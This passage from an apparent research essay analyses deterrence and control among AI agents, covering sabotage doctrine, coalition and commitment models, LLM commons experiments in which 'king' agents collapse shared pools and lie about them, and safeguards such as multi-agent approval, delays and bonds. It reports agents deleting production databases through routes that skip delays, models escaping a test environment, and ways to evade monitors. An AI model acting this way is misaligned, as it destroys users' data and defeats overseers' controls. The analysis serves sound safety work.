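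MAIM also reverses part of the usual approach to nuclear stability. Ellsberg and Kent wanted each side's retaliatory weapons to be safe from attack, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's most ambitious AI projects to remain vulnerable. They recommend understandings against fortifying data centers, which they compare to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Under this arrangement, a state has little reason to strike first as long as its rival could still sabotage its AI project in return. But if a state's ability to sabotage came to depend on the AI in its own data centers, the side that struck first could disarm the other.

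Covert sabotage can be mistaken for an accident, because training runs often fail on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for an attacker, but a state that can't tell the difference may blame a rival for an accident. It may also mistake a rival's sabotage for an accident, and then it learns nothing about the rival's resolve. Sabotage that only delays a project also doesn't deter very well, because the state can try again, just as an AI agent can if the others only block its commands.

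Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would carry out the threat. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a project. The leading AI countries are the United States and China, so bombing data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also skeptical in their 2025 essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

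The doubts are strongest when the race is slow and ambiguous. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. States have also gone to war out of fear of a rising rival. But a threat that becomes believable only once the AI is improving that fast leaves little time for sabotage. It would also come during a crisis, when each side would be most afraid of the other's next move.

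*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to artificial general intelligence, but it also suggests that carefully designed deterrence, alongside cooperation, might offer an alternative to racing.

MAIM was still a disputed proposal in late 2026. In October, Rendall and colleagues considered it an open question whether states could disable a rival's AI program or would dare to try. They quoted President Trump's declaration from the month before that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not suggest a government that fears sabotage, but they saw no sign yet that China was bent on racing to superintelligence. MAIM predicts such restraint, but a state might also hold back because it doubts that superintelligence is near or because it has other uses for the money.

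## What happens when one agent is stronger or growing faster

The five agents have so far been interchangeable, so whichever one attacked, the other four had the same means of stopping it. Real agents will differ in hardware, skills, access and rate of improvement, so a group that can restrain every member today may be unable to restrain one of them next year.

### Strength, understanding and speed

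A can have an advantage over the others in three ways, and each changes a different quantity. If A is better at resisting a response, fewer of the agents that survive its attack can shut it down, so the chance of punishment afterwards, s, falls. If A does things the others don't understand, they take longer to recognize an attack, so the detection rate λ falls. If A is faster, the damage time D shrinks.

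In the table's starting case, A needs an hour to disable the others. They notice at a rate of 1 per hour and need half an hour to respond. Each of the four victims has a 10% chance of surviving with the power to shut A down. For a prize of 5 units a day, A holds back if there is at least a 50% chance that the others will stop or punish it.

| Change | Chance of stopping A, x | Chance of punishing it afterwards, s | Chance of either |
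|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 39% | 34% | 60% |
| A is stronger: each victim's chance falls to 2% | 39% | 8% | 44% |
| A is harder to understand: λ halves | 22% | 34% | 49% |
| A is faster: D falls to 45 minutes | 22% | 34% | 49% |

Any one of these changes is enough to end deterrence. Shortening the attack by 15 minutes does as much harm here as halving the detection rate. The other agents mostly need a quicker response to counter a fast agent, but that is of little use against an agent they can't understand if they don't notice its attack.

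The categories overlap somewhat. A strong agent may also be able to resist the cutoff during its attack, which lowers x as well as s. An agent that understands the others better than they understand it can work out what they look for and choose an attack they would miss.

### When removal is permanent

Strength also affects who would join whom. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups in which any coalition with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else. Those removed never return, the survivors divide the spoils in proportion to their power, and no promise is binding. Each member therefore has to consider what its partners will do next before joining a coalition.

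If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them hold more than half of the total of 12 and could remove the third. But if agents 3 and 4 removed agent 5, agent 4 would hold more than half of the remaining 7 and would remove agent 3. Agent 3 can foresee this, so it refuses to join. The weaker member of either other pair refuses for the same reason, so no pair attacks.

When three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest has more than half of the total and removes the other two. It does this once its power exceeds 7, the combined power of the others. The group is as peaceful when the strongest agent's power is 6.9 as when it is 5, but at 7.1 that agent removes both of the others.

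The balance can also break without any agent becoming that strong. If the weakest agent grows from 3 to 4, the powers are 4, 4 and 5. The two equal agents then combine to remove the third, which is safe because neither will have the majority it would need to remove the other afterwards. A gap of 0.1 between them would restore their distrust. Two copies of one AI model on identical hardware might be exactly equal in power, which two states never are.

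Being the strongest isn't always an advantage in this model. If an agent with a power of 10 joins the group of 3, 4 and 5, the three weaker agents together have 12 of the total power of 22 and remove it. They can do this safely because they know the remaining trio will be stable. The strong agent can't find allies, because in any coalition with one or two of the others it would hold more than half the power and would remove them next.

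The same reasoning implies that among five agents of nearly equal power, like A to E, three will remove the other two and then stop. Any three have a majority, and three nearly equal agents form a stable group, as agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 do. Acemoglu and colleagues recount, however, that the economist Gordon Tullock thought a junta would tend to shrink until one man was left.

Few groups are stable in this model because it assumes that a majority always succeeds and loses nothing by attacking. In the terms used for interdiction, x is 0 for a coalition with more than half of the power and 1 for any other. More groups would be stable if attacks could fail or did lasting damage to the attackers. Still, a balance among AI agents may depend on differences in power too small for anyone to measure, and an upgrade to one agent could suddenly end it.

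### A closing window

Suppose A currently needs four hours to disable the others, and this time halves every year. The others don't improve, so they still notice attacks at a rate of 1 per hour and need half an hour to respond. By the timing formula, their chance of stopping A is 97% now, 78% after one year and 39% after two.

For a prize of 5 units a day, which requires an x of 50%, deterrence fails after about 21 months. It fails after eight and a half months for a prize of 15, and after about six months for a prize of 21. To keep x at 97%, the others would have to double their detection rate and halve their response time every year. If they improved only their detection, after three years they would have no chance of stopping A, because A could finish within the half hour they need to respond.

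The other agents can do this calculation too. A has done nothing wrong, but the others know roughly when they will lose the ability to stop it, and until then they may be able to remove it. *The Balance of Power* (1989) makes this point about states, which may fight over an imbalance they expect even if there is none today.

Waiting has a benefit for the others, since A might stop growing or turn out to be harmless, but A also becomes harder to remove as it grows. If their chance of removing it stayed the same, they would do best to wait until the window was about to close. Suppose an attack on A has a 90% chance of succeeding today and a 60% chance in a year, and the others lose everything if it fails. If they care mainly about the long run, attacking today is better than never attacking if they think A is more than 10% likely to eventually attack them. In a year, that threshold rises to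 40%. They therefore need less evidence against A to attack today than in a year, when they will have seen more of its behavior.

A can foresee this too, so it has a reason to hide its growth. Fear of a preventive attack also gives it a reason to strike first.

### Why a promise may not help

A could try to keep the peace by promising the others a generous share of its future output. Like the weak firm's offer in Wiseman's price wars, this promise may fail because nothing makes A keep it once A is stronger. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this commitment problem in 1995. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the problem leads to war when power shifts quickly enough, and gives a condition for how quickly.

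Suppose A and B share 10 units a day. A fight would permanently destroy 20% of this, and the winner would get the remaining 8 units a day. A would have a 30% chance of winning a fight today, but a 60% chance from tomorrow onward.

B gets an expected 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 units a day if it fights today. From tomorrow, A could get an expected 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units a day by fighting, so A won't accept less, and B can expect at most 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. If B's discount factor is above about 0.92, B prefers to fight today, even if A offers B all 10 of today's units.

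A permanent split of 6.5 for B and 3.5 for A would be better for both than a fight today, which is worth 5.6 to B and 2.4 to A. But A would break that agreement tomorrow.

According to Powell's condition, the sides fight if one period's shift in power is larger than what a fight would destroy. In this example, if the players are very patient, the shift is 2.4 units a day, because what A could get by fighting rises from 2.4 to 4.8. A fight would destroy only 2 units a day, so they fight. If A's probability of winning rose only to 50%, the shift would be 1.6 units a day and they could reach a deal.

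Gradual growth is less dangerous than a sudden jump. If A's probability of winning rose from 30% to 60% in 20 equal daily steps and δ were 0.95, A could keep the peace by taking only about 1 unit a day at first and more as it grew. Each day, both sides would then prefer the deal to a fight. But AI agents may often grow in jumps, because a developer can replace a model with a much better version in a single day.

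Better monitoring doesn't solve this problem. In Powell's model, both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims, and they still fight. His example is the approach of the Second World War. Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s but went to war as it became more confident that it could not accept what he wanted. Monitoring that showed B exactly how fast A was growing could likewise lead B to attack sooner.

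The problem can also arise when the sides are bargaining over a source of power, as states do over strategic territory. For AI agents, processor time is one such source, because an agent that gets more of it may become better at taking the rest. In Fearon's analysis, which Powell extends, the sides never fight if small concessions lead only to small changes in power. The declining side gives up a little more each time. But the sides may fight over a single concession that changes the balance a lot, such as a mountain pass. If fighting would destroy 20% of the value, Powell's result makes war certain only when the concession raises the probability of winning by at least 25 percentage points. B might therefore let A have a few more processors every month but fight to keep the administrator's password.

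Powell also describes the motive in McBride and Skaperdas's model, which is to fight once because arming forever can use more resources. If the others had to double their detection rate every year just to keep up with A, they might decide to remove A so that they no longer had to.

### Can the weaker agents balance the strong one?

States have traditionally responded to a rising power by forming alliances against it. In *Multilateral War Bargaining*, Krainin models such alliances with three players whose strengths are fixed and known, and finds that they always avoid war. Alliances still matter because the threat of war affects how much each player gets. A stronger ally makes the alliance more threatening to the player left out, but that ally also demands a larger share.

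Peace is harder to keep when strengths change. Krainin and Wiseman (2016), in *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems*, study any number of countries whose military strength varies partly by chance. If the countries are patient enough, war is inevitable and quickly spreads through the whole network. This resembles Wiseman's result about price wars, in which patience also doesn't protect anyone.

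For less patient countries, Krainin and Wiseman find that peace is easier when countries are equally strong or when some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. The number of countries has no consistent effect. A group of AI agents therefore won't necessarily become more stable by adding members. Each new member is a potential ally against the strongest agent, but it may also become a rising power later.

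In the coalition model, weaker agents can sometimes balance a stronger one. Agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can unite against an agent with a power of 10, because their combined power is greater and they can trust one another afterwards. Agents with powers of 3 and 4 can't stop an agent with a power of 8, however willing they are to cooperate, because their combined power is only 7. Weaker agents that want to balance A must act while their combined power still exceeds A's, which is also when a preventive attack is most tempting.

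### What unequal power did to groups of language models

*When Transparency Backfires*, discussed earlier for its experiments with bribery, cites a direct test of unequal power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave groups of four agents a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent could take up to $30, in multiples of $3. Whatever was left then doubled, up to $120, but if less than $12 was left, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

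An agent earned $1 for every $3 it took from the pool, while every $3 left in the pool paid each of the four agents 75 cents. Taking more was therefore slightly better for the agent in any single round but much worse for the group. Starting from a full pool, the group could take $60 a round, or $15 per agent, indefinitely.

Borah compared four versions of the game, adapted from an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. In one, all four agents were equal and chose at the same time. In another, a "boss" chose last, after seeing what the others had taken, but had the same $30 limit as them. In a third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In the fourth, the king was also the only agent that saw the size of the pool, and could lie to the others about it.

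The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models. Each figure is based on five games in which all four agents ran the same model.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king | With a king that reports the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
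| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, this survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king that could lie than in groups of equals. The boss had no right to take more than anyone else, so moving last with full knowledge of the others' choices was enough to lower survival. Each cell had only five games, and several of these models were old by 2026, but the pool lasted significantly less time, in the statistical sense, in all three unequal versions.

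Being able to spot the king's lies didn't help much. In a separate test, Borah gave models the previous state of the pool and what everyone had taken, then asked whether a king's announcement was true. o4-mini got every question right, yet its groups with a lying king lasted 1.2 rounds on average. GPT-4o-mini recognized only 6% of false reports, and its groups did equally badly. The game gave the weaker agents no way to punish the king or talk to one another.

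*Restitution Over Deterrence* tested what happens when the weaker agents can respond. In its fishing game, one greedy agent caused the fish stock to collapse within two or three rounds, and social pressure did not prevent it. When a majority vote could immediately return the greedy agent's catch, the agents kept cooperating, and results were 2.7 to 4.3 times better across four families of models. However, the greedy agent was not strong enough to ignore the vote, and an agent that could ignore it presumably would have.

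The kings' behavior is also hard to explain as self-interest. With GPT-4o-mini, a group with a king earned $42 in total before the pool collapsed, usually in the first round or just after it. Four equals running the same model earned $1,032, or $258 each, so the king would have earned far more as one of them. The six models scored 92% to 96% on a test that asked them to choose between taking everything at once and taking a sustainable amount over several rounds, but some of them still took everything when they had the power to do so.

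GPT-4o was an exception. In one game Borah details, GPT-4o, playing the king, took little until the final round and then took a large share. The theory of repeated games predicts such restraint from a patient agent, but this restraint gives no protection against an agent that can choose which round is the last.

### The case for a dominant agent

A dominant agent may have little to gain by defecting. If A already receives 13 of the group's 15 units a day, disabling the others would bring it only 2 more. The interdiction probability needed to deter it is then (15 − 13)/(15 − 1), or about 14%, compared with 86% when it receives 3 units. By this measure, the most dangerous agent is powerful but has a small share, as A does just after a sudden improvement.

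The group could keep the peace by giving A a share that reflects its power, although this would leave less for the others. That works only if the others still have some chance of stopping or punishing A. If A can finish an attack before they respond and leave no one able to retaliate, any gain is enough to make attacking worthwhile. Borah's kings are another reason for caution, because they destroyed an arrangement that benefited them greatly.

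A lasting lead may also be safer than a race between near equals. Krainin and Wiseman's finding about preserved inequalities and the reasoning behind the commitment problem both suggest this. If A's lead stays constant, the others gain nothing by attacking A now instead of later, and A has no reason to use its lead before losing it.

The strongest agent could be the monitor instead of a potential attacker. Suppose one monitor, M, detects attacks at a rate of 4 per hour and responds in six minutes. It would stop a one-hour attack 97% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary agents in this section's first table. As the only monitor, M also couldn't rely on other agents to do the watching.

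But nobody could stop M if it defected. Suppose A has a 10% chance of attempting an attack in a given year. With the ordinary monitors, the group has about a 6.1% chance of losing everything. With M, the risk from A falls to about 0.3%, but M itself might defect. M is the better choice only if its chance of defecting is below about 5.8% a year, so an operator needs good reason to trust M considerably more than A. In the coalition model, no agent would meet this condition, because any member with a majority uses it.

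Some evidence suggests that leaders can help groups of language models. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Self-Organizing Leadership*, agents shared a common resource, and elected leaders who proposed agendas raised the groups' welfare and survival rates. Those leaders coordinated the others and had to win an election, whereas Borah's kings could take what they wanted. The effect of unequal power therefore seems to depend a good deal on what the powerful agent is allowed to do.

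Telling a leader to put the group first doesn't make it safe from bribery, however. In *When Transparency Backfires*, allowing payments between agents lowered the earnings of GPT-5.6 Luna groups with such leaders by 5.5% when the record was private.

The operator would also have to keep making M faster and more perceptive. If A's damage time kept halving every year, from one hour to 30 minutes and then to 15, M's chance of stopping A would otherwise fall from 97% to 80% and then to 45%. But each improvement would make M harder to remove if trusting it proved to be a mistake.

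## Designs that stop the act or make it less rewarding

An operator that relies on fast monitors has to keep making them faster as A improves. The operator can also change the other quantities that determine whether an attack is worthwhile. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Design | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Approval by several agents | Raises x, the chance of stopping an attempt |
| Delays, staged execution and backups | Lengthen the damage time D and raise s, the chance of punishment afterwards |
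| Removing the capability | Leaves fewer agents able to attempt the act |
| Reducing or sharing the prize | Lowers w, A's daily income after a successful attack |
| Bonds | Make cooperation worth more than an attack that forfeits the bond |

### Approval by several agents

A system could require others' approval before one agent can permanently remove another. A request for removal can be legitimate, for example when an agent is faulty. Approvers don't have to be faster than the requesting agent, because the removal can't happen until they approve it. An attack is also blocked if an approver has stopped working, whereas a monitor that has stopped working would let it through.

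If each approver wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly approve one harmful request in a million (0.01³). That would meet even the 99.9999% standard calculated earlier for a population of a million agents. But three copies of one model may misjudge the same requests, in which case all three will approve 1% of harmful requests, the same as a single copy.

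Approvers also refuse some legitimate requests. The next table assumes that each does so 5% of the time and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| All of three approvers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 14% |
| Any three of four approvers | 1 in 250,000 | 1.4% |

The three-of-four rule is somewhat less safe but refuses far fewer legitimate requests. It also needs a limit on repeated requests. If A could ask once a minute without penalty, and the answers were independent, A would have about an 88% chance of getting a harmful request approved within a year.

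It is optimistic to assume that models make independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. Each model was wrong on roughly 30% of 1,000 items. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

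Using approvers from different model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, the correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If the same correlations applied to approvers that are each wrong 1% of the time, a second approver from the same family would cut harmful approvals from 1% to about 0.5%, and one from another family would cut them to about 0.35%. Full independence would cut them to 0.01%. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors. None of these tests included an agent looking for a request everyone would approve.

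Approvers can also have a stake in the decision. Suppose A asks B, C and D to approve the removal of E, and offers to split E's 3 units a day four ways. Each of them would then get 3.75 units instead of 3, so a majority can remove a minority for gain and still satisfy the three-of-four rule. Giving E a veto would prevent this, but a faulty agent could then block its own removal. Giving the veto to an approver that gains nothing from the decision, such as a human operator, would avoid both problems. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a rule of this general kind, in which some approvers have vetoes and riskier changes require more approvals from a more varied group.

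The main drawback of requiring approval is the time and attention it takes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are. In records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, they counted 1,904 points where their rule would have required approval, or about 1.6 per run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex. It proposes blocking some acts outright, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a human. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an act is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should require beforehand.

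### Peer k-oversight

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, by Sarah Mohsen and Pavel Naumov, studies how to divide control so that several agents could each have prevented any harm. A group has peer k-oversight if, in every course of events that ends in harm, at least k agents each had a point at which they could have prevented it, whatever the others did. If A needs approval from all of B, C and D, a successful attack involves four such agents, because A could have refrained and each of the others could have refused. Peer (k + 1)-oversight protects against a plot by k agents.

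Their main example has three lakes and six factories. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes:

| Factories | Lakes they can use | Agent that decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 1 or 2 | Red |
| 2 and 5 | 2 or 3 | Amber |
| 3 and 6 | 1 or 3 | Green |

The factories act in order from 1 to 6, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads.

After three factories have acted, either each lake has one load, or one lake has two, another has one and the third has none. In the first case the fish are safe, because only two of the remaining factories can reach any given lake. In the second case, suppose lake 1 has the two loads. Its fish die only if factories 4 and 6 both use it as well. Red controls factory 4 and Green controls factory 6, so either agent can save the fish by choosing its other lake. The same holds for the other lakes, so the design has two-oversight,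 meaning that whenever fish die, two agents could each have prevented it.

Two agents are enough. If one controls factories 1 to 3 and the other controls 4 to 6, each can put one of its loads in each lake. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, for a total of three.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that, in general, if any division of control over a set of decisions achieves k-oversight, some division among just k agents does too. The proof assigns each decision point a rank, with harmful outcomes at rank 0. A single decision can lower the rank by at most 1, and every decision point offers at least one choice that doesn't lower it. Agent 1 gets the decisions at rank 1, agent 2 those at rank 2, and so on up to k. If the process starts at rank k or higher, it can reach harm only by passing through every rank from k down to 1, and at each one the agent in charge could have chosen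 not to lower the rank. An algorithm can find such a division, or show that none exists, in time that grows only moderately with the number of decisions (polynomial time).

Red can save the fish, but the theorem includes no incentive for it to do so. Two copies of one AI model also count as two agents, even if they would make the same mistake. The fewest agents that achieve k-oversight may therefore not be the safest number to use. The formal model covers only the decisions its designer has listed, so it leaves out any attack that A invents later.

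### Delay, staged execution and backups

The nine-second database deletion mentioned earlier caused a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* appears to give the account of PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. Customers who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested through its programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway recovered the data and has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

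By the timing formula, a long delay makes up for very slow monitors. If the others take a day on average to notice an attack and half an hour to respond, they have almost no chance of stopping an attack that takes nine seconds. If a delay stretches the attack to 48 hours, their chance rises to 86%, just enough to deter A from attacking for a prize of 15 units a day. If they also notice within 12 hours on average, the chance is 98%. This assumes that A can't shorten the delay and that the others can cancel the act during it.

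Staged execution splits a large act, such as removing every other agent, into smaller ones that the survivors can punish. If the system lets an agent remove only one other agent a day, A can't remove all four others until at least three days after the first removal. B may be lost on the first day, but C, D and E are still there to shut A out. A backup of B that A can't reach would let the others restore B as well as punish A.

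Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup of B fails the second requirement if restoring B requires A's permission. No backup can meet the third if A has published B's private data.

Restoring an old copy can also do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved version of a file, they undid the agent's edit but erased what a colleague had added since. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's work if the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

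Few systems can currently undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember past work, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined. The ability to undo effects outside the agent's own system, such as a payment, was even rarer.

Delay also holds up urgent, harmless acts, such as deleting a leaked password. For agents that trade with one another, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements but notes that people can contest or undo the agreements only at human speed. Other agents may have acted on a bad agreement many times before a person can undo it.

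### Ways around the gate

Railway already had a suitable delay when the agent deleted the database, but the agent deleted it through a route that had no delay. Something similar happened at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, when an incident involving its AI coding tool, Kiro, interrupted a service. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that Amazon normally required. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI, and said the disruption was very limited. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

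An act can also avoid the gate because someone misclassified it. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own classification of 481 tools with the developers' labels. The labels implied a different class for 118 tools, and 20 tools that needed approval under Waghmare and Sufi's classification would not have needed it under the labels. Their own list is only a draft. One of them reviewed 148 of its ratings with AI help, agreed with 75, and rated most of the others as harder to reverse. Their system treats unknown acts as irreversible, which is safer but requires more approvals.

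### Removing the capability

An agent that can't perform an act doesn't need to be deterred from it. Nagaraj and Lee favor prevention partly because deleting a dangerous capability works however capable the attacker becomes, whereas detection has to improve as attackers do. In the Railway case, the agent found an access token that covered the customer's entire account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Narrower tokens limit how much an agent can destroy, whatever its reasons.

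Removing most agents' ability to attempt the act also helps. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents in the earlier example could attempt it, and those 100 were no more dangerous than the rest, the chance of a loss in a century would fall from 9.5% to about 1%.

The five agents need the power to cut each other off for defence, so taking it away to protect B from A would also leave B unable to stop A. One solution is to let any agent suspend another for an hour without approval, but require three approvals for permanent removal. B can then respond to an alarm within seconds, and a false alarm suspends an agent for only an hour. If A suspends all four others, it can't get the approvals for permanent removal, and the others return after an hour and can punish it.

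Removing a capability works only as long as A can't regain it. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped a test environment meant to contain them. Removal also takes away the capability's benefits, so an operator may be unable to remove the most useful capabilities.

### Lowering the prize

The required interdiction probability, x* = (w − v)/(w − z), also depends on the prize, w. In the table, A's daily income is fixed at v = 3 units if it cooperates and z = 1 unit after a failed attack.

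| Daily income after a successful attack, w | Required interdiction probability, x* |
|---|---|
| 15 | 86% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 3.5 | 20% |
| 3.1 | 5% |
| 3 | 0% |

As w approaches v, the numerator approaches zero and the denominator approaches 2. Even poor monitors can then deter A, and at w = 3 A gains nothing by defecting, even if it is certain to succeed.

One way to lower w is to make the agents depend on one another. If each agent holds the only key for running its part of the system, A would get no extra output by disabling the others. But ordinary failures would also spread. If every agent needs all the others and each breaks down on 1% of days, the whole system is down on about 5% of days.

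Sharing the prize has a similar effect. In Tan's model of a race, an equal split between the first and second to deploy removes the incentive to be first. Tan suggests a treaty with a "windfall clause" that would redistribute the profits. But if A has disabled everyone else, nobody can make it share, so a promise to share doesn't lower w. A fixed limit on how much processor time any agent can use would lower w, provided A couldn't change the limit after the attack.

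A smaller prize helps against attacks made out of fear, because an agent that gains less by striking first needs to be more certain that it will be attacked before it strikes. It doesn't prevent accidents, or attacks by an agent that isn't pursuing processor time.

### Contracts, bonds and liability

In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, models cooperated most under contracts, but a contract deters A only if somebody can collect the penalty. A bond solves part of this problem because A hands over the penalty in advance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents deposit computing resources and lose them if they break a contract. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the companies that provide agents register promises about the agents' behavior and deposit collateral before anyone uses the agents.

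Suppose A deposits processor time that earns it 6 units a day while it keeps the rule. Cooperating is then worth 3 + 6 = 9. If a custodian outside A's reach keeps the deposit after any attack, a successful attack is still worth 15 and a failed one 1, so x* falls from 86% to (15 − 9)/(15 − 1), or 43%. If A can seize the deposit when its attack succeeds, a successful attack is worth 21, and x* is (21 − 9)/(21 − 1), or 60%.

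| Daily income from the deposit | x* if the deposit is out of A's reach | x* if a successful A keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 6 | 43% | 60% |
| 12 | 0% | 46% |

A large enough forfeitable deposit, securely held, can deter A even if nobody can stop the attack. But a deposit that earns 12 units a day earns four times A's ordinary income, so A's developer would probably have to provide it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that larger deposits also make honest operation more expensive and can reduce an honest agent's effort.

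Existing proposals use bonds mainly to pay for damage. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that locks up collateral before an agent acts and uses it to cover losses that remain after a repair. In tests on a database, this cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repair alone. The system excludes leaks and irreversible transfers, because nobody can reliably limit or measure those losses beforehand. The researchers say such acts need strict approval instead.

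The scheme from Bindschaedler and colleagues also needs somebody to dispute false claims. Suppose a watcher would lose as much from a mistaken challenge as it would gain from a correct one. It then has no reason to challenge a claim unless it is more than 50% sure the claim is false, and it must be surer still if checking is expensive. The scheme doesn't pay watchers, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that false claims may go unchallenged where little money is at stake.

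Liability imposed after an attack is weaker than a bond because it requires a surviving claimant, a working court and someone able to enforce the judgment. Suppose a court would take 20 units a day from A after a successful attack. If there is a 50% chance that the claimant, court and enforcer all survive, A's expected income from success falls from 15 to 5 units a day, and x* falls from 86% to 50%. If there is no chance that all three survive, A's expected income stays at 15 and x* stays at 86%, however severe the law is.

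### Competitive pressure

Approvals, delays and deposits put an agent at a disadvantage against rivals that do without them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models this problem for competing AI labs. If one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with what is at stake. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the stake, and with five, more than 15 times. Otherwise, the rivals speed up. A voluntary pledge by all the labs to slow down would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

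A common rule with penalties has a better chance of working. Skipping an approval to save time is an ordinary defection, like neglecting to watch, so even a small chance of getting caught can deter a patient agent. But the threat of punishment fails if A skips the approval only once, to disable the other agents. To prevent that, the system itself has to reject any command without the required approvals.
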